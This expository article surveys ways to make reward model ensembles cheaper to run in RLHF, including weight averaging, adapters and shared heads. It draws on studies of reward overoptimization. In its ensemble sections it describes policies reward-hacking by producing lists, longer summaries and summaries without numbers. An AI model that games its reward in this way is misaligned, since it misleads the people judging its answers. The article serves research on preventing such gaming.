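# Cheap Substitutes for Reward Model Ensembles: Weight Averaging, LoRA Adapters and Shared-Backbone Heads

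## Reward models, overoptimization and full ensembles

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their comparisons, and a language model then trains to get high scores. The reward model predicts human judgments imperfectly, so a language model that trains hard enough against it ends up producing bad answers that score well. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking. One defence is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several separately trained reward models. Ensembles help, within limits, but each added model takes more computation to run, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same protection with less computation.

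### From preference pairs to a score

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected such data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to a prompt and trained on every pair the ranking implied, which is 36 pairs for nine answers. Their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even carefully collected preference data contain many contested judgments.

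Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer, the reward head, which outputs a score. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write this score as r(x, y) = Wᵀh(x, y), where x is the prompt, y is the answer, h(x, y) is the list of features the network computes at its last layer, and W is a list of weights of the same length.

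The link between scores and preferences comes from Bradley and Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ at

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss on the pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, which causes problems for ensembles later on.

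### Optimizing against the score

The policy is the language model that the developer wants to improve. The simplest way to use a reward model on it is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but the returned answers follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones. The shift is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate. For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is actually an upper bound. It gives 1.8 for n = 16 and only 8.4 for n = 12,500, so best-of-n needs a lot of computation to produce even a moderate shift.

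Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes many small updates, each raising the expected reward. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy at the start of training, and β sets the size of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the current policy's own answers, is the KL divergence between the two policies, so the term penalizes moving away from π₀. Ouyang and colleagues said they applied such a penalty at every token to limit overoptimization of the reward model.

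### Measuring overoptimization with a gold reward model

Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of true quality, but collecting enough human labels costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human with a larger reward model, called the gold reward model because its scores are defined as the truth. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized policies against only the proxies and tracked the gold score.

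The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted constants, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The constant a describes the early gain and b its erosion. The slope is zero at the peak, which is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards tested it at n = 60,000, so the test checked a prediction rather than a fit to data they already had.

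Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both gave better gold scores. In their runs with a KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. This suggests that a penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward model but doesn't correct the model's errors.

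More labels do repair it, slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range of data, √log M itself grows by only 40%. A plain log M fits nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less secure than the slowness. They also derive an upper bound on the gain from an idealized model in which answers have independent, normally distributed qualities:

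gain ≤ s·√( 2·min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

In this bound, s is the standard deviation of quality, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), raising it further brings no gain, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide the extra optimization.

A developer can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. Overoptimization decreased with each round, but the improvements levelled off after about three, and some overoptimization remained at the end under every variant they tried. Ensembles are a different kind of remedy, meant to make better use of existing labels.

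### Full ensembles and their combining rules

Gao and colleagues discuss a simple account of overoptimization in which the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then selects for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any apparent gain comes from noise. An ensemble that averages five proxies with mutually independent noise cuts the noise variance to a fifth, which raises the real share of the gain from one half to five sixths.

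Five sixths is optimistic, since reward models trained on the same pairs share many errors. Noise of this simple kind can only reduce a gain and, as Gao and colleagues point out, cannot make the gold score fall. The gold score does fall in their experiments, so the reward model must have errors worse than ordinary noise. An ensemble may help with those errors too. If one reward model greatly overrates a strange answer and the others do not, their scores spread out, and the spread can serve as a warning.

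A full ensemble consists of k complete reward models, fine-tuned separately, called its members. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the members' scores R₁, …, Rₖ into one reward:

- Mean: m = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ
- Minimum, or worst case: min Rᵢ
- Mean minus a multiple of the variance: m − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − m)²

The constant λ sets how strongly disagreement is penalized. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance. The standard deviation has the same units as the score.

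Three members scoring two answers are enough to make the rules part ways.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 4.67 | 2.16 |
| Answer B | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

A has the higher mean, 2 to 1, but B has the higher minimum, 0.5 to −1. With a variance penalty, B scores higher once λ exceeds 0.22. At λ = 0.5, for example, B scores 0.92 and A scores −0.33. Subtracting half the standard deviation instead favours A, 0.92 to 0.80, while subtracting all of it favours B. The behaviour of a penalized rule therefore depends heavily on its coefficient.

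The scores alone are not enough to determine which answer should win. If A exploits a bias that members 1 and 2 share, such as a preference for long and confident answers, then member 3's low score is correct and B is the right choice. If member 3 has simply underrated a good answer, the cautious rules reject the better answer. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum can reduce performance for this reason. Its advantage is that an overrated answer is blocked as long as one member does not overrate it, whereas one member's gross overestimate can raise the mean enough for the answer to win.

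Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all come out of one expression:

−β log[ (1/k) Σ e^(−Rᵢ/β) ].

They reach it by imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards the lowest-scoring members but is penalized for the shift in proportion to β. The result is the mean when β is very large, because the adversary shifts nothing, and the minimum when β is zero, because all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring member. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so the coefficient λ on the variance penalty equals 1/(2β).

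Their derivation also shows that the variance penalty can lower a score too far. With λ = 1, answer A above receives 2 − 4.67 = −2.67, far below the lowest score that any member gave it. The exact expression, with the matching β of 0.5, gives −0.45 and can never drop below the minimum. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five members and normally distributed scores, the typical error of the estimate is about 71% of the true value. In practice, the choice of rule may matter less than the theory suggests. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules, with the mean usually the best or close to it and the minimum generally worse than the others.

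### Centring the scores

All of these comparisons assume that a score of 2 means the same thing from every member, but the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't ensure this. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. Two members can therefore make identical predictions about every preference pair and still give very different scores.

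Suppose member 3 in the table happened to finish training with scores 3 points higher on this prompt. It would give A a score of 2 and B a score of 3.5, still preferring B by 1.5 points. The minimum would then be 2 for A and 1 for B, so the minimum rule would switch to A. The variance would fall to 0.67 for A and rise to 1.17 for B, so the penalized rule with λ = 0.5 would also switch to A, even though no member's preference had changed. Ranking by the mean alone would be unaffected, because the shift raises both answers' means by the same amount.

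Eisenstein and colleagues removed the ambiguity during training. They added a small penalty on the square of r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻), which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero on every prompt and so gives all ensemble members a common origin. Gao and colleagues had earlier shifted each reward model after training so that the initial policy's answers had an average score of zero. This removes one overall offset per model but leaves any offset that varies by prompt. Hong and colleagues used a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in a whole training batch towards zero, but they introduced it to curb extreme scores in single reward models rather than to make ensemble members comparable. Reward models that learn from a separate label on each answer, such as "factual" or "not factual", do not have this ambiguity.

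### The result to match

Coste and colleagues were the first to systematically test ensembles against overoptimization in language models, and other researchers have tried to match their result with methods that use fewer computing resources. Coste and colleagues followed the set-up of Gao and colleagues but used public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same 46,000 prompts with the same settings. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting values of the reward head and the order of the data.

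With clean labels and 44-million-parameter members, all three combining rules improved the final gold score in best-of-n, at n = 12,500, by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. The gains were larger when a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. These percentages depend on the gold scale's arbitrary zero point, but win rates do not. With clean labels, answers chosen with the variance penalty had a consistent, moderate advantage over those chosen with a single reward model, winning 57% of comparisons.

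The clean-label runs are also weaker evidence about overoptimization than about performance, because there was little decline for an ensemble to prevent. Coste and colleagues report that overoptimization in best-of-n was difficult to observe at the values of n they could feasibly run, and they used noisy labels to bring it out.

PPO pushes the policy much further, and the decline was clear. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, and both ended with better gold scores than a single reward model. Adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated overoptimization with no notable loss of performance. For a single reward model trained on noisy labels, a KL penalty alone had to be 20 times larger to stop overoptimization, and it lowered quality considerably. The members' scores are consistent with the explanation that conservative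 rules keep the policy away from answers on which members disagree. The variance among members nearly tripled during PPO on the mean, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who worked with human preference data, drew a more cautious conclusion. On a summarization task, an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed raised the best-of-n win rate over the initial policy from 85.3% to 87.3%. Some exploits survived because every member rewarded them. A method that matched a full ensemble using less compute would have the same limitation.

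### What a full ensemble costs

An ensemble of k members needs k complete reward models in memory and k scoring passes for every answer. Five copies of a 6-billion-parameter reward model like InstructGPT's have 30 billion parameters in total, which take up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each. PPO already needs memory for the policy, a frozen copy of its starting point for the KL penalty, and a separate network that estimates future reward. In best-of-n with n = 12,500, a five-member ensemble requires 62,500 scoring passes per prompt.

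Coste and colleagues considered the compute needed for an ensemble acceptable because fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes far less than pretraining a larger one. That argument concerns training, and it is strongest where no larger pretrained model is available. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, object that the memory and compute needed to run an ensemble grow in proportion to the number of members. Larger reward models also consistently perform better, so a developer with room for five small reward models could often run one large one instead.

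The substitutes for a full ensemble avoid most of this duplication. Weight averaging averages the members' parameters and keeps only the resulting model. LoRA adapters give each member its own small set of trainable matrices, added to the frozen weights of a large shared model. With multiple reward heads, each member is only a final layer, and one pass through a shared network, the backbone, supplies the features for every score.

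## What makes ensemble members differ

Combining several reward models helps only as far as their errors differ. If every member overrates the same answers, five members give no more protection than one. The substitutes share most or all of their parameters, so they may save computation by losing the differences that make an ensemble useful. Whether they do depends on what counts as a difference and how much the members of a full ensemble differ.

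### Parameters, scores and errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put all members' scores on a common scale and split each score into three parts:

Rᵢ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bᵢ(x) + eᵢ(x, y).

Here q is the answer's true quality, bᵢ is member i's per-prompt offset, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine, and eᵢ is member i's error on this answer. Let ρ be the correlation between two members' errors over many answers to a prompt, averaged over all pairs of members. Member diversity is 1 − ρ, which is zero when all members make the same errors and one when their errors are uncorrelated.

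Two reward models can have very different weights and still make identical errors. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not the scores.

Different scores on familiar answers are better evidence, but still not enough. Subtracting one member's score from another's for the same answer cancels both the answer's true quality and any error the two members share. If one member overrates an answer by 5 points and another by 6, their scores differ by only 1. Reward models also learn from answers that people have compared, while an optimized policy produces answers unlike those. Members that agree on the training distribution may or may not agree outside it. The ρ relevant to overoptimization is therefore the one measured on the policy's answers, and it can change as the policy changes.

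### The variance of an average of correlated errors

Suppose that each of k members has errors with variance σ², and that every pair of members has error correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var(mean error) = (1/k²)[ kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² ] = σ²[ ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ].

With σ² = 1 and five members, the variance of the ensemble average is 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 at ρ = 0.2, and 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 at ρ = 0.8. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². At ρ = 0.8, five members reduce variance as much as 1.19 independent ones would, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.25.

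The effect on best-of-n sampling is smaller still. Afrin and Shihab prove that if large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, the winning answer's average overstatement, apart from the offsets, is at most √(2v log n). If v is the variance of the mean error, averaging five members lowers this bound by 40% at ρ = 0.2 but by only 8% at ρ = 0.8.

When ρ is positive, we can interpret each error in the formula as the sum of a component c that all members share, with variance ρσ², and a component specific to the member, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the specific components but leaves c unchanged. The cautious combining rules don't remove c either. If every member overrates an answer by 3 points, the mean and the minimum both rise by 3, and the variance among members doesn't change.

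This also limits what disagreement can reveal. If the members have the same offset, their expected variance on an answer is

σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k.

The scores of five members have an expected variance of 0.16 both when σ² = 0.2 with uncorrelated errors and when σ² = 1 with ρ = 0.8. But the error variance of their mean is 0.04 in the first case and 0.84 in the second, 21 times as much. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that one cannot identify a shared error from the members' scores alone, because counting it as part of the true quality would leave every score unchanged. Detecting it requires outside information, such as human labels or answers that a program can check.

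### From data order to the fine-tuning seed

Changing the order of the training data is probably the weakest way to make ensemble members differ. Each member still sees the same preference pairs with the same labels, and much of the effect of their order averages out over training. A different learning rate changes how far the weights move from their pretrained values, but the members still start from the same weights and train on the same data.

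A different initial reward head has a more direct effect. If the whole network trains, the head's weights determine which way each early update pushes the backbone's features, so two random heads can lead to different features as well as different final layers. Resampling goes further by giving each member different training data, although all the samples come from one dataset and carry any biases its labelers had.

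Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, which usually controls both initialization and data order. The seed can matter more than one might expect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which studied language models rather than reward models, found that runs differing only in adapter initialization and data order had a training variance about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. But differences in benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether two runs share their worst errors.

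The ranking of these weaker sources rests more on reasoning than on measurement, because most published ensembles vary several of them at once. There is better evidence that members differ more when their pretrained models differ than when only their fine-tuning does. WARM has an intermediate option, in which members start from different checkpoints of one earlier fine-tuning run.

### Disagreement among members from one pretrained model

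Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, were among the first to find that this kind of ensemble lacks diversity. They wanted to use disagreement between members to decide which answers people should label next. They started each member as a copy of one pretrained language model with a new random reward head, then trained the entire network on human comparisons of summaries. To add diversity, they randomly weighted each preference pair 2 or 0 for each member, so that each member learned from about half of the pairs.

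The main model had 417 million parameters. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 unlabeled pairs and requested a label for the one that looked most informative, up to 4,096 labels in total. Choosing the pair that the ensemble members disagreed on most did not produce a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random.

That failure could have had other causes. The pairs may all have been about equally informative, or the selection rule may have made poor use of a good uncertainty estimate. To test the estimates against a known answer, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on a subset of the pairs, with labels drawn from those probabilities. For each pair, they could compare the ensemble's disagreement (the variance of its members' predicted probabilities)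 with its error (the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's).

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, so even the larger ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data raised the correlation slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Although disagreement was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong, the ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, and those made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

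Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model, they argued, lets a reward model learn from few labels but also keeps the members alike. They did not test this explanation by training members from different pretrained models, and they studied only summarization, using summaries from existing datasets rather than from an optimized policy. A rank correlation of 0.36 is still somewhat useful, and they thought ensembles of thousands of members might be adequate. That would be a reason to want members that need very little compute, if these were no more alike than members that need more.

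### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues made the missing comparison, between ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds and ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning seed. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

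The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with their source. The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The differences appeared once the reward models had to choose among a policy's answers. Given 64 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models picked the same one in 43% of cases if they shared a pretraining seed and in 26% if they did not. For the smallest models, the figures were 59% and 30%.

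Rescoring the winning summaries shows how much this difference helps to detect inflated scores. At 3 billion parameters, an unselected summary scored 0.67 on average, and the best of 64 scored 2.88 under the reward model that chose it. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored those winners 0.25 points lower, at 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed scored them 0.53 lower, at 2.35. Across the three model sizes, on TL;DR and the assistant task, the drop from changing the fine-tuning seed was 27% to 59% of the drop from changing the pretraining seed. Neither drop captures inflation that all the models share.

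More diversity also made the ensembles better. The table gives win rates over the initial policy when the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers was selected by the mean score of five members. A larger T5 reward model judged the wins.

| Task | Member size | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
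| TL;DR | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On TL;DR, ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds achieved about 40% of the improvement that ensembles with different pretraining seeds did. On the assistant task, they achieved between 50% and 70%. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the members and might have shared their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare answers for the largest reward models. In this comparison, different pretraining seeds again did better on TL;DR, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on the assistant task. Both kinds beat a single reward model.

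In reinforcement learning, the results depend on size. These are the average scores that the larger reward model gave policies trained on the mean reward from five ensemble members, at two settings of the KL penalty β.

| Task and member size | β | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 220 million | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
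| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

If a policy's score falls when the KL penalty is relaxed, that is a sign of overoptimization. With 220-million-parameter members on the assistant task, relaxing the penalty lowered every policy's score. The policy trained with an ensemble of different fine-tuning seeds lost nearly all of its score, while the one trained with an ensemble of different pretraining seeds lost less than a third. With 770-million-parameter members on TL;DR, only the policy trained with different pretraining seeds kept improving. At 3 billion parameters, the two ensembles were about equal on this measure. Policies trained with the same penalty weight, β, can differ in KL divergence, but Eisenstein and colleagues report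 that different pretraining seeds generally gave a better balance of reward against KL. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's scores. On factual news summaries, both kinds of ensemble helped only a little.

Even different pretraining seeds left a large shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that survived in the ensembles:

- Assistant answers turned into lists. About half of the ensemble-trained policy's answers were lists, against roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data.
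- TL;DR summaries doubled in length.
- The longest stretch that TL;DR summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers, which makes factual mistakes easier to avoid.

In the training data, people slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more. The reward models all extended that preference to lengths and amounts of copying that the data did not cover. This shared error is an example of the component c in the variance formula, and optimization pushes the policy toward such summaries because no ensemble member gives them a low score.

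### Reward models from different families

Ensemble members can differ by more than a seed if they start from language models with different architectures, training data and developers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2 with identical preference data and settings. They then scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. More preference data narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. But reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much data.

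This shows that the base model has a lasting effect on the scores. It doesn't show directly that errors are less correlated, since nobody can say whether "love" or "freedom" is the right answer. *HARVE* (2026) tested errors more directly by running eight released reward models on pairs of a good answer and a version altered to exploit reward models. On average the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, and their weaknesses varied. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one Llama-based model preferred the good answer only 21% of the time and another 40%. An ensemble needs members with different weaknesses, although an exploit that works on two members can still raise the mean score.

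Afrin and Shihab estimated the correlation itself. They combined four reward models, two based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and measured errors against a separate reward model based on Llama. Depending on which language model wrote the answers, the four were equivalent to 1.49 or 1.56 independent members, which corresponds to an average ρ of 0.56 or 0.52. Pairs of DeBERTa-based models had a higher implied correlation, between 0.72 and 0.84, but Afrin and Shihab did not test pairs from different families, so they draw no conclusion about the effect of family.

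These correlations are probably too high. The Llama-based model makes errors too, and subtracting its score from every member's adds the same error to all of them, which can't be distinguished from an error the members already shared. When Afrin and Shihab compared it with another possible reference model on open-ended prompts, the two models' rankings of answers were negatively correlated, so at least one was a poor measure of quality. A test on school mathematics problems needed no reference model because a program could check the answers. Five reward models together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The policy was so weak that only 41% of the problems had any correct answer to select.

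Studies of language models that answer questions or act as judges, without reward training, also find strongly correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The evidence on whether model family matters is mixed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found higher correlations between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.64 to 0.83 in small models' numerical estimates, with no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. Using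 base models from different families therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

### How much cheap methods can lose

Pretraining members separately was the most useful source of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. The usual full ensemble lacks it because its members are fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Weight averaging, LoRA adapters and shared-backbone heads cannot easily restore it, since they also normally build on a single pretrained model. These methods should therefore be compared by how much further each reduces diversity.

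Determining what makes ensemble members differ requires evidence about their errors. Some adapter methods add a nuclear-norm term in training to push the adapters' parameters apart, but different parameters can still produce the same errors. Reward heads that start far apart may also converge during training.

The variance formula also shows why comparisons with a full ensemble can mislead. Suppose a full ensemble of five has ρ = 0.8 and a five-member substitute has ρ = 0.9. Their error variances are 0.84 and 0.92, against 1 for a single reward model. The substitute achieves only half the full ensemble's reduction in variance, yet its variance is only about 10% higher, which a small experiment could easily miss. If the two perform equally well, the substitute may have preserved the members' diversity, or the full ensemble may have had little diversity to preserve. Including a single reward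 model in the same experiment helps to distinguish these cases. If the full ensemble barely beats the single model, matching the full ensemble is only weak evidence that the substitute preserves diversity.

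## Averaging the weights of several reward models

Weight averaging combines an ensemble into a single reward model by averaging each parameter across the members. Scoring an answer then takes one pass through one network, however many members were averaged. Ramé and colleagues introduced the method for reward models as WARM (weight averaged reward models). They adapted it from image classification, where researchers had already averaged fine-tuned models into "model soups".

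A network's output depends on its weights in a highly nonlinear way, so averaging the weights of five good reward models can give different scores from averaging their outputs, and could easily produce a bad reward model. Whether WARM can replace an ensemble depends on when the two methods agree, and on how different the reward models can be before the methods stop agreeing.

### The procedure

All members start from the same pretrained language model. Ramé and colleagues first fine-tuned this model to write summaries like the preferred ones in their training data. They then attached a reward head and trained only the head, a step known as linear probing. A head with random weights would send misleading updates into the backbone early in training and distort its pretrained features. A probed head already fits those features, so further training should change the backbone less.

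All WARM members start with the same probed head, so they lack the random heads that help make the members of other ensembles differ.

Each member is then fine-tuned separately on the preference pairs, with the pairs in a different order and slightly different settings. Ramé and colleagues drew the learning rate from three values (0.00001, 0.00004 and 0.0001) and set dropout, the share of units randomly switched off at each training step, to 5% or 10%.

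Members can also start from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning on summaries lasted 12,000 steps, and members started from the checkpoints at 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps. Ramé and colleagues call this Baklava, after the diamond-shaped pastry, because the members' paths diverge from one pretrained model and converge in the average. It requires no extra training because all the checkpoints come from one run. Starting from much earlier checkpoints drastically reduces the reward model's accuracy.

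The last step is the average itself. If φᵢ is the list of all of member i's weights, the final model has the weights

φ̄ = (1/k) Σ φᵢ.

The averaged model has the same size and architecture as one member, so replacing a five-member ensemble with it cuts memory and the number of scoring passes to a fifth. Training takes as much compute as it does for the ensemble, because each member needs a complete fine-tuning run, but the runs can happen in parallel on machines that don't communicate.

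### Linear mode connectivity

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how averaging can fail. Suppose its output is

r(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x).

With w = (1, −1) and v = (1, −1), the output is x for every input. Swapping the two units gives a network with w = (−1, 1) and v = (−1, 1), which computes the same function. But averaging the two networks' weights gives w = (0, 0) and v = (0, 0), so the output is always zero.

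This problem arises at every layer when two large networks start from different random weights. Nothing in training makes unit 17 of one network learn the same role as unit 17 of the other, and the networks may not even learn the same set of features. Ramé and colleagues note that starting both from the same random weights doesn't solve the problem, because their training paths can still diverge early on.

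A longer shared start does help. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), a study of how early training shapes a network, reports that in earlier experiments on large vision networks, runs that shared their first few epochs ended up in the same connected region. Pretraining is a much longer shared start. By the time fine-tuning begins, each unit already has a role, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to alter it.

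Researchers call the property that makes averaging possible linear mode connectivity. A "mode" here is a solution that training has found, and two modes are linearly connected if performance stays high along the straight line between them. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues coined the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). For reward models, Ramé and colleagues state it as

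Acc( (1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂ ) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂), for every λ between 0 and 1.

Acc is the share of preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer at least as high as the other. If both members are 76% accurate, every model on the line between them must be at least 76% accurate.

This pattern has been observed in fine-tuned models, but nobody has proved that shared pretraining always produces it. Ramé and colleagues checked it on pairs of their own reward models and acknowledge that earlier work on fine-tuned networks had found some limits to it. A developer can run the same check with little compute by testing the averaged model on held-out preference pairs before using it.

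### Why averaged weights give nearly averaged scores

Linear mode connectivity guarantees that the averaged model is accurate, but not that its scores match an ensemble's. Ramé and colleagues justify the match with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its derivatives there. They mention this short argument without writing it out.

Fix one prompt and one answer, and let r(φ) be the score as a function of the weights. Let δᵢ = φᵢ − φ̄ be member i's displacement from the average. To second order,

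r(φᵢ) ≈ r(φ̄) + g·δᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ,

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, both taken at φ̄. Now take the mean over the members. The displacements sum to zero, so the gradient term vanishes:

(1/k) Σ r(φᵢ) − r(φ̄) ≈ (1/2k) Σ δᵢᵀHδᵢ.

The left side is the difference between prediction averaging and weight averaging. For two members whose weights differ by d = φ₁ − φ₂, the right side equals dᵀHd/8. Doubling d therefore quadruples the difference between the two averaging methods.

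The members' disagreement grows more slowly, in proportion to the distance itself. For two members, r(φ₁) − r(φ₂) ≈ g·d. Members can therefore disagree noticeably while the averaged model still scores close to their mean.

In a toy model whose score is the product of two weights, a and b, the arithmetic is exact. Here, a can represent how strongly the backbone responds to some feature, and b how much the head rewards it.

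| Member 1 (a, b) | Member 2 (a, b) | Members' scores | Mean score | Score of averaged weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.21 and 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.25 and 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The members in the second row are five times as far apart and disagree five times as much (2.00 against 0.40), but the approximation error is 25 times as large.

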